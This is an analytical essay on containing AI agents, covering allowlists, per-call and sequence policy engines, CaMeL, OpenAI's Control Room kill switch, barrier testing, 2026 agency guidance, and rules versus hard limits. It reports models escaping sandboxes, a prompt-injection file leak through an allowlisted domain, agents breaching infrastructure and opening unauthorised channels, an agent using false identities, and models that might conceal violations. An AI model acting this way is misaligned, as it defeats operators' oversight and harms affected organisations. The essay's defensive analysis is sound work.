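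Anthropic reports that its models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to complete a task. Multiple layers of isolation help contain such a failure if they do not all depend on the same component. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six isolation mechanisms. Two of them work from outside the virtual machine's operating system, so they would still work if the agent gained full control of that system.

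### Allowlists and the approved domain

Few agents are useful without network access, so companies often allow connections to a short list of addresses and block the rest. Claude Cowork's allowlist had to include the address of Anthropic's service, because the product cannot run without that service.

An outside researcher showed that this was enough to leak a user's files. A malicious document in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, using the key to upload other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload, as designed, because the destination was on the allowlist.

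Anthropic came to see each entry on the list as permission for everything an agent can do at that address, rather than as a filter on destinations. For Anthropic's own service, this included uploading files to any customer's account. Anthropic added a second check that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. The check runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Claude Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

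The same problem would arise with the PocketOS database. Suppose PocketOS had put its agent behind an allowlist that included Railway's address, so that the agent could add web domains there when needed. If Railway accepts requests to add domains and requests to delete data at the same address, the list would have let the deletion through.

Anthropic draws another lesson that bears on Anderson's third condition. The widely used isolation software in its products held up, but the proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed. People have spent years attacking and repairing the common tools, whereas only the company has tested its own code.

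### Policy engines that check each call

A policy engine examines the request as well as the destination. *Progent*, a 2025 paper by Shi, He and colleagues, describes one for language-model agents. Its policies name a tool and set conditions on the arguments, such as allowing a payment tool to send money only to listed recipients. Ordinary code compares each tool call with the policies before the tool runs. The first version of the paper reported results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails and other material that an agent reads. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from about 41 per cent to about 2 per cent, with little loss in the tasks the agent could do. Progent can also use a language model to write the policies. It still enforces them reliably, but they are only as good as the model's judgment.

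*AgentSpec* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, presents a small language for writing rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule might apply whenever the agent is about to run code, check whether the code deletes files and, if so, stop the agent or ask the user. In the paper's experiments, such rules prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe runs by coding agents and every hazardous action by simulated household robots, and each check took milliseconds. When a language model (OpenAI's o1) wrote the rules instead, they caught about 87 per cent of the risky code. If the tests resembled real use, that would be a little under an eightfold reduction, short of the tenfold reduction that layer of protection analysis requires.

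A policy engine has to work out what a command will do before it runs, which can be hard to tell from the command's text. For example, a policy might allow only database queries that begin with SELECT, the command for reading data, but in PostgreSQL such a query can call a stored function that deletes rows. The database server is better able to catch this, which is why the read-only account ranks higher.

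*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates IBM's policy system for its agent CUGA. A user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, and a filter on the request blocks it. The demonstration then supposes that an attacker has rephrased the request and got past the filter. The agent writes code that would drop a database, but a second check scans the code for sensitive tools and pauses until a person approves. The first check looks for keywords or similar meanings, so it can miss a paraphrase. The second examines the code the agent is about to run, so it is harder to evade by rewording the request, though it presumably misses any tool that nobody has listed as sensitive.

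Shlomov and colleagues also found that the policy system made the agent more useful. GPT-4.1's completion rate on one set of 26 business tasks rose from 28.5 to 66.2 per cent. The system's policies include step-by-step guidance and warnings about unreliable tools, so better instructions probably account for much of the gain. The tests measured task completion, not how many harmful requests the system would stop.

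An action may change between the check and its execution. An approval might cover an earlier draft of a command, or rest on evidence that has since gone out of date. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, propose a permit that covers one exact action and works once. In 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same permit at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded each time. Such a permit would stop an agent from reusing approval for deleting a test database to delete the live one. Wu and colleagues say the permit does not guarantee that every action needs one.

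Policies are easiest to write when the actions are few and numerical. Osprey, a framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for AI agents that help run particle accelerators, checks every write to a channel (a named setting, such as the current in a magnet) against a list of channels that the agent may change and limits on their values. Physicists know what current a magnet can take, so they can set the limits without predicting what the agent will try. But limits on individual settings can still allow a harmful combination of settings that are each acceptable alone.

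### Policies on whole sequences

An agent can break a policy by combining steps that are each allowed. For example, an agent that may read the customer database and send email can leak the data, and checking either step alone would not reveal the problem. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it proposes to do next, and the state of the organisation. The function returns the probability that the next step would break the policy, and a policy engine uses these probabilities to keep expected violations across all the company's agents below a chosen limit.

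They treat ordinary access control as the special case that ignores the agent's earlier actions. A prompt instruction does not fit the definition, because it makes some sequences of actions less likely without evaluating any of them. In the PocketOS case, a policy on sequences could have blocked any outside request that used a credential the agent had found during its task.

Some violations involve more than one agent. In one example, a bank keeps its advisory and trading staff apart. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a job to the trading agent. Each agent has stayed within its permissions, so only a policy engine that tracks both can detect that information may have passed from advisory to trading.

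Schneider's monitor could already track whether an agent had read a customer file, so policies of this kind are not new in principle. Kaptein and colleagues add an organisation-wide view and probabilities. The probabilities are the weak point, because the paper lists the calibration of risk as an open problem and reports no experiments. If someone sets a sequence's probability at 1 per cent when it is 20 per cent, the engine will consistently enforce the wrong limit.

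### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, separate an agent's decisions from the material it reads. Their system, CaMeL, works as follows:

1. One model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program that calls the tools it needs.
2. A second model reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts information from it. This model has no tools.
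3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the security policies and refuses calls that break them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the week's support tickets, and one ticket contains the sentence "delete the customer table". The program has no deletion step, because the first model wrote it without seeing the tickets. The sentence can distort the summary, but it cannot add a tool call. If a ticket supplies an email address, a policy can use the address's label to block sending customer data there.

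CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with this protection, against 84 per cent for the same kind of agent without it. It also used nearly three times as much text as an ordinary agent, which makes it slower and more expensive. Seven percentage points is a modest loss for protection that does not depend on a model resisting persuasion. But the guarantee covers only attacks that arrive through data, and only if someone has written suitable policies. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee pasted in the malicious request herself. CaMeL's first model would have planned for it as the user's own request, and only a policy against sending credentials out could have stopped the attack.

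### Stopping an agent that has already started

The measures so far refuse a particular action. A monitor with a stop button lets the agent act and halts it when something appears to be wrong. OpenAI introduced a system of this kind, Control Room, in November 2026 for its research computers. According to ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026), it works in these steps:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe enough) and gives it an identifying number.
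2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces output only if the answer is yes.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room refuses the job's later requests. The job's own code may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model.

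In September, before OpenAI had such a mechanism, a model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, although it was expected to. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

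Control Room comes fairly close to a reference monitor for one resource, the model's output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check in the inference layer because researchers' own code is scattered and changes often, whereas inference requests pass through a few uniform paths. If Control Room breaks down, the inference engines refuse all requests, much as the springs in the cutter's contactors cut the motor's power when the relay loses its signal. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this "fail-closed" behaviour applied first to research on the most advanced models and was due to cover the rest within days. It adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

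For the database, though, Control Room belongs at the bottom of the ranking. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to work, because the system stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and even an instant stop would have been too late once the command had reached Railway. The 35 seconds also begin only when a person or system decides to intervene. OpenAI had earlier told its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a warning was a false alarm. It estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference being monitored.

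A stop button is more useful against harm that builds up over time, such as an agent that spends hours probing other people's systems. Cutting the response time from two and a half hours to 35 seconds could make a large difference in such cases. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the 35-second figure. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results, and no count of how often it has stopped jobs or how many alerts were false.

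### Testing the barrier

OSHA's lockout rule requires workers who have locked out a machine to verify that it is isolated before they start work on it. They usually do this by pressing the start button to check that nothing happens. Two incidents in 2026 show why people who run AI agents need an equivalent check.

In the first, Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills on machines that were supposed to have no internet connection. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that helped run the tests, the machines were connected, and the models reached real organisations. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* points out that the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. The connection made those written instructions false, and a model that believed them had some reason to treat a real company as part of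 the exercise. One attempt to connect to an outside address from the test machines would have exposed the mistake.

The second case would have needed a harder test. Before the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI had set restrictions to keep its agents off the internet during a security evaluation. The agents found weaknesses in research infrastructure that several jobs shared, and CIOL reports that they also set up unauthorised communication channels. The restrictions might well have passed a simple connection test, because they blocked the obvious route. Finding the weaknesses beforehand would have required a tester who tried to get past the restrictions.

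For the production database, the simple test is to attempt a deletion from inside the agent's sandbox, with the agent's own credentials, on a disposable copy set up in the same way. Code that compares a request with a fixed list gives the same answer every time, so one refusal is good evidence that the route is blocked, whereas testing a model might take hundreds of trials. But the refusal is no evidence about other routes, and a new token or a changed setting can make the result worthless. The company should therefore repeat the test after every change and occasionally ask a skilled attacker, human or AI, to look for routes it has missed.

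### Official guidance in 2026

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's site, suggests that before adopting an agent for repetitive work, an organisation should consider other solutions, including reducing or eliminating low-value tasks. This applies the top level of NIOSH's hierarchy to software. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes the agencies' further advice that organisations should not give agents unrestricted access to sensitive data, should have a central point that decides on each action, and should prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

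In August, after agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that the centre urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the centre's interim advice is to run agents in a robust sandbox at all times, add safeguards beyond the model's own wherever a failure would be intolerable, and be able to "pull the plug" immediately. The NCSC also asks organisations to make their agents' traffic easy for others to identify, which helps outsiders if these safeguards fail.

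In October, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating what they call "super intelligence" (SI) agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include giving agents the least access they need, strict allowlists with traffic routed through a monitored gateway, and controls designed on the assumption that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes the recommendation to test and attack controls before deploying them. After an incident, operators should confirm before restarting that the allowlists, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the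 incident, for instance by replaying it.

The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". It lists policies alongside controls, so an agent that breaks a written rule can cause a control incident even if it bypasses no mechanism. But the definition excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions, since these count as instructed. It would therefore exclude the leak through Claude Cowork's approved domain, although the same barrier could fail whether or not the action was instructed.

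The TechRadar article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices on monitoring cover the model, harness, host and network but omit the identities and access tokens through which a deployed agent does most of its work. This omission matters in a case like PocketOS, where the only unusual thing about the deletion request was who had used the token to send it. The practice on least access would still cover such a token if the company knew it existed.

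## The argument that a rule is not a control, and the objections to each premise

People who deny that a rule is a control usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. A control over a party must reduce risk by an amount one can rely on without assuming that the party cooperates.
2. A rule that leaves an action possible reduces risk only through the cooperation of the party it addresses.
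3. So a rule is not a control over the party it addresses.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must dispute at least one premise. It applies only to the party that is supposed to follow the rule, so it is narrower than the slogan "a rule is not a control".

### May a control depend on cooperation?

Premise 1 is partly a choice of definition. ISO counts any measure that modifies risk as a control, and under Leveson's STAMP a supervisor's order counts if the supervisor checks that it is followed and corrects lapses, so the premise is false on either account. Accident records cannot settle a question of definition, but there is good reason to think the narrower definition marks a useful distinction. People often install a safeguard because they doubt that someone will behave, and a measure that works only if that person behaves does not remove the doubt.

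This reason doesn't cover every case. A visiting contractor may be willing to leave the steam valve alone but not know that a fitter is working on the pipe. He can learn this from the sign. Requiring protection that works without his cooperation addresses a different risk, which is that someone will be unwilling to cooperate.

Another objection is that the premise would exclude every operator's response as a protection. The control-room operator at the solvent plant reduces risk only if she acts on her alarm, and that seems to be cooperation. But the premise excludes only the obedience of the party being controlled, who is the tanker driver. When the operator closes the valve, the delivery stops whether or not he cooperates. Analysts credit her response in layer of protection analysis for the same reason.

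A machine can fail that test as easily as a person. Suppose the plant's automatic shutdown used the same gauge that the driver watches. If the gauge stuck at half full, the driver would keep pumping and the shutdown would not trip. The shutdown would deserve no credit in that scenario, although it is a solid piece of equipment.

Premise 1, read literally, would also exclude the padlock, because a colleague with bolt cutters has to choose not to use them. Defenders of the premise therefore need to say what kind of uncooperative party they mean. A padlock is enough to stop a colleague who is careless or in a hurry. An AI agent that can write and run its own code is closer to the colleague with bolt cutters, so a block that would easily stop an office worker may not stop the agent.

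### Sanctions

Lessig (2006), in *Code 2.0*, writes that governments usually regulate by threatening punishment, which gives people an incentive to obey. Governments therefore do not count on people's goodwill. Lessig adds that the threat is more effective when the authorities can trace who did what, because the expected penalty for breaking the rule goes up.

If someone gains g by breaking a rule, and inspectors catch him with probability d and fine him F, then breaking the rule pays on average only when g is greater than d × F. Suppose a contractor saves £200 by skipping a lockout, and inspectors catch one offender in 20. Skipping it then loses money on average if the fine is above £4,000. If better records let inspectors catch every second offender, a fine above £400 would be enough.

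So a rule can restrain a contractor who has no wish to cooperate. This refutes premise 2 if "cooperation" means goodwill, but not if it means choosing to comply for whatever reason, since the contractor still has to know the rule, remember it and think of the fine before he acts. The second meaning is the relevant one for many accidents. The man who knocked the toggle switch on the asphalt mixer with his elbow was not weighing up a penalty, so a larger one would not have stopped him. Discipline may reduce mistakes by making people more careful, as it seems to have done at the company that used only tags, but it does nothing once a mistake has happened.

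Sanctions are harder to define for an AI agent. Developers can lower a model's reward during training when it breaks a rule. This may work well, but it works by changing the model's weights, so the trained model need not anticipate any penalty when it acts. Such training is more like adjusting a machine than threatening a worker. An operator can revoke an agent's credentials after a violation, but that protects the database by making the action impossible, as a lock would. The operator can also put a threat in the system prompt. The threat then becomes part of the input text, and anyone relying on it has to measure how much it changes the agent's behavior.

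Some models may behave as if a future loss mattered to them. The threat of retraining could then deter violations, but it would also give those models a reason to conceal any they committed.

Fining the company is more straightforward, because a fine can persuade it to put customers' records out of the model's reach. Someone still has to detect the violation, which is harder when the rule exists only in a prompt. WorkOS's *Why deterministic policies break down for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a regulator who asks a company to prove that its support agent did not open a certain customer's billing record. If the only safeguard was a sentence in the system prompt, the company has no record of a decision to allow or refuse access, because nothing outside the model made that decision. WorkOS sells access-control software and so has an interest in making this argument, but a separate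 log of what the agent opened would supply the missing evidence regardless of the vendor.

### Rules addressed to someone else

A rule can also restrain a party it does not address. Suppose the server that holds a company's code releases a change to production only after a named employee approves it, and the company forbids her to approve any change that deletes customer records. The coding agent may never see this rule, but a deletion it writes will not run unless she breaks the rule or misses the deletion. The company depends on her cooperation and the server's check, not on the agent's cooperation.

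This is compatible with the argument's conclusion, but it makes the slogan misleading. The rule "Do not approve deletions" is an essential part of a control over the agent, even though it is not a control over the reviewer. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) similarly argues that when technology makes an act impossible for most people, norms still guide those who design, own and run the technology. Regulation is always a norm for some people, even where others experience it only as a constraint. Legislators have long used this indirect method. For example, a law that compels children to attend school also limits what their parents can do.

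The arrangement protects the database only if the agent cannot bypass the reviewer. The agent must not have her password, and no other copy of it may approve in her place. She also has to recognise a deletion, possibly under pressure. In the AI Security Institute's worst incident, an agent used false identities to argue for its malicious code, but a human reviewer blocked it.

Timothy B. Lee makes a general case for such safeguards in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025). He responds to a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, who warned that competition might force organisations to cut back on expensive human checks of AI decisions. Lee replies that people have always delegated work to others who might pursue their own goals, and have developed tolerable ways of supervising them.

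He prefers to limit an agent's access instead of approving each step, much as an employer issues a key that opens only one office. When he tried Claude Code, he often did not understand the commands it asked him to approve, soon found the requests annoying and gave blanket permission for many of them. Limiting access is easier with agents than with staff. An employee does many different jobs in a week and needs broad access, whereas a company can run a separate copy of an agent for each task, in a sandbox that holds only what the task requires. If the result is poor, the company deletes that copy and tries again. Before any code goes live, automated tests check it and an experienced developer reviews it. The company then releases it gradually, perhaps to 1 per cent of users at first, and can restore the old version if something goes wrong.

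Very little of what Lee describes requires the agent to obey anything, although he presents it as supervising agents the way we supervise people. The sandbox contains a disobedient agent as well as an obedient one, and the review is a rule for the reviewer to follow, not the agent. So his case supports premise 1 more than it challenges it.

Lee's confidence in sandboxes has held up less well. He wrote that with a sandbox in place nobody needs to monitor the agent closely, but OpenAI's restrictions did not contain the agents that breached Hugging Face. His method also suits work that can wait, such as code that sits in a queue until someone has read it, whereas an agent that answers customers acts as it goes. Lee expects programmers to spend the time that agents save them on reviewing code, but agents may produce code faster than people can review it, which is close to what Bengio and Hinton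 feared.

### What it costs to remove an action

Even if the argument is sound, a company should not necessarily replace its rules with blocks. Suppose an agent that is blocked from deleting anything discovers at three in the morning that a copy of the customer table is open to the internet. Deleting the copy at once would probably be right, but the block prevents this as well as disastrous deletions. A rule could allow deletion when leaving the data in place would clearly do more harm, but that exception would also let an agent delete data after misjudging the harm.

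How often this problem arises is open to dispute. WorkOS argues that most decisions that seem to need judgment only need better data. For example, whether an agent may delete a document can depend on who owns it, which ordinary code can look up. But some requests satisfy every condition and still defeat the purpose of the task, or combine circumstances that nobody foresaw. A spending limit can also be precise while the request that triggers it is vaguely worded. In such cases, WorkOS would let a model flag a request or propose an answer but never grant permission, because an attacker who can mislead one model can try to mislead the next.

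Physical restraints raise the same difficulty. A discussion of Lessig's work in Cato Unbound notes that speed bumps may enforce a speed limit, but may also lead to deaths if they delay ambulances.

### Hard and soft limits in airliners

Aircraft makers have had to choose between a limit that pilots cannot exceed and one they can. In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers can therefore hold back a command that would take the aircraft outside its "flight envelope", the range of safe flight, by stalling it, rolling it too far or overloading its structure.

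Airbus uses hard limits. If the pilot of an A320 holds the sidestick fully to one side in normal operation, the aircraft banks to 67 degrees and no further. If the pilot pulls it fully back, the computers keep the wing just short of a stall. With the flaps up, they also keep the load between −1 and 2.5 g, where 1 g is the ordinary pull of gravity. Boeing chose soft limits for its 777. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel resists, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder. If the aircraft gets too slow, the pilot has to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up.

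In supervisory control theory, Airbus's limit removes exceeding it from the pilot's action set, while Boeing's limit leaves that action available. Boeing's limit is still much stronger than a written rule, because a pilot is unlikely to hold a heavy control wheel over by accident.

Supporters of soft limits cite China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in February 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, twice the load the aircraft was designed to meet in service. This damaged the aircraft, but everyone survived. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have prevented such a sharp pull-out. Supporters of hard limits can answer that the dive began when the aircraft rolled over after an engine lost power, and that a limit on bank would have resisted the roll. The 747 also levelled out at about 9,500 feet, so a gentler recovery might have been enough.

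The usual example in favor of hard limits is American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. When the ground warning sounded, the crew had to climb as steeply as they could without stalling. With a hard limit, a pilot can pull all the way back at once, and the computers keep the aircraft at the steepest safe angle. That might have saved Flight 965, though its speed brakes were still extended and would have reduced the climb even with a hard limit.

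Both sides can cite the A320 that landed on the Hudson River in January 2009 after birds disabled its engines. All 155 people on board survived. US investigators found that the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had improved the outcome by starting an auxiliary generator, which kept the protections working, including the one against stalling. Sullenberger has since objected that the software stopped him from raising the nose slightly more and softening the impact.

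A hard limit also depends on the computers having accurate information. In October 2008, one faulty data unit on a Qantas A330 sent false readings of the angle at which the wing met the air. The flight computers needlessly pushed the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. In November 2014, two sensors froze on a Lufthansa A321 that had left Bilbao, and the computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet, and the captain had to keep pulling on the stick to hold it level. After consulting engineers on the ground, the crew switched off one of the data units, which removed the hard limit, and landed safely.

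Sometimes the limit is missing when the crew needs it. Airbus (2023) explains that its protections survive any single system failure but can be lost after certain multiple failures. The aircraft then switches from "normal law" to another mode, such as "alternate law" or "direct law" (SKYbrary, *Flight Control Laws*). This happened to Air France Flight 447, an A330, over the Atlantic in June 2009, when ice blocked its speed probes. Without the hard limit, the crew had only a stall warning. One of the pilots held the nose too high and stalled the aircraft. The warning sounded repeatedly, and all 228 people on board died.

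Single accidents can't show which design is safer overall. Airbus says the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection have had 89 per cent fewer loss-of-control accidents, but it includes Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits. The figure therefore isn't evidence that hard limits are safer than soft ones, and newer aircraft are also better in other ways. SKYbrary's *SE040*, a safety recommendation for new airliners, calls for protection against low speed and excessive bank "using hard or soft limits".

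### An emergency override for an AI agent

Boeing and Airbus both left pilots a way to override the limit, by force on the 777 and by a switch on the Lufthansa A321. An operator of AI agents can provide a similar switch, but can't use force in the same way. Pushing a heavy wheel takes effort, so it is fair evidence that the pilot intends to exceed the limit. Software can repeat a refused command, or add a word such as "force" to it, with almost no effort. A limit that an agent could override this way would be little better than an instruction.

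An override for an agent should therefore require something the agent cannot supply, such as a key held by an engineer on call. Software companies call the usual arrangement "break-glass" access, which is a sealed account with wide powers that alerts other staff when someone opens it and locks again after a set time. The agent that found the exposed customer table could wake the engineer, and she could delete the copy.

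She might take ten minutes, which is tolerable for most databases but not for an aircraft about to hit a mountain, so hard limits are generally easier to justify for office agents than for pilots. A pilot can also look out of the window and see that a sensor is wrong, whereas an agent often has little information that the blocking software could not also use. If agents come to run equipment where seconds matter, there will be stronger reasons to give them a faster override and to test how often they would use it wrongly.

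### "Must not" and "cannot" in law

Lawyers have debated the same choice since the 1990s, mostly about people. Lessig writes that "a locked door is not a command" but a physical constraint, and he thinks computer code constrains people in the same way. For example, the internet company America Online could respond to harassment by adding a rule to its terms of service or by blocking all contact between two members. Lessig's concern is partly political, because a company or government that can write the code no longer needs to persuade anyone to obey.

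Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, describes a shift from telling people what they ought to do towards determining what they can do. He places the technologies on a spectrum from soft to hard. A car might support the speed limit by warning drivers who exceed it or reporting them to a central registry, or it might replace the rule by making speeding impossible.

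People do not always accept the replacement, even when it would save lives. Brownsword recalls a US scheme for cars that would not run unless the occupants fastened their seat belts. The Department of Transportation estimated that the scheme would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year. Congress rejected it in 1974, after a debate in which opponents treated the car as a private space.

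Part of the objection concerns discretion. A driver who speeds to reach a hospital breaks a rule, but he can explain himself afterwards and a court can excuse him. A speed limiter prevents him from speeding, so he arrives late. Brownsword also worries about moral development. He takes up the philosopher Shannon Vallor's picture of an Athens whose laws work so smoothly that citizens almost never do wrong, though they cannot explain why they act as they do. Neither writer would call such people fully moral.

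The other part concerns the right to challenge a decision. *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, from the COHUBICOL research project on law and computation, credits Brownsword with the claim that a law nobody can disobey is management or administration, not law. It adds that the same is true of a norm that nobody can contest in court. Ződi and Bódig likewise hold that guidance is normative only while non-compliance remains practicable. For these lawyers, a prohibition is a law partly because people can disobey it, which is also why it fails to be a control under premise 1.

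The worry about moral development does not easily apply to AI agents, because withholding a database credential from a language model does not deprive a citizen of the chance to do right. The worry about contesting decisions does apply, because agents' decisions affect people. If a policy engine refuses a customer's refund, she cannot argue with it and needs someone with the authority to hear her case and change the result. Ződi and Bódig note that on internet platforms, the handling of such disputes has already moved from courts and other public institutions to the platforms' own complaints procedures.

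Coded conditions can make such a complaint easier to decide. WorkOS points out that a policy engine can record which policy and version it applied and why it refused, whereas a model's refusal leaves only text that another version of the model might not produce. A customer who can see the condition that blocked her refund can argue that it is unfair, or that the company applied it to the wrong facts.
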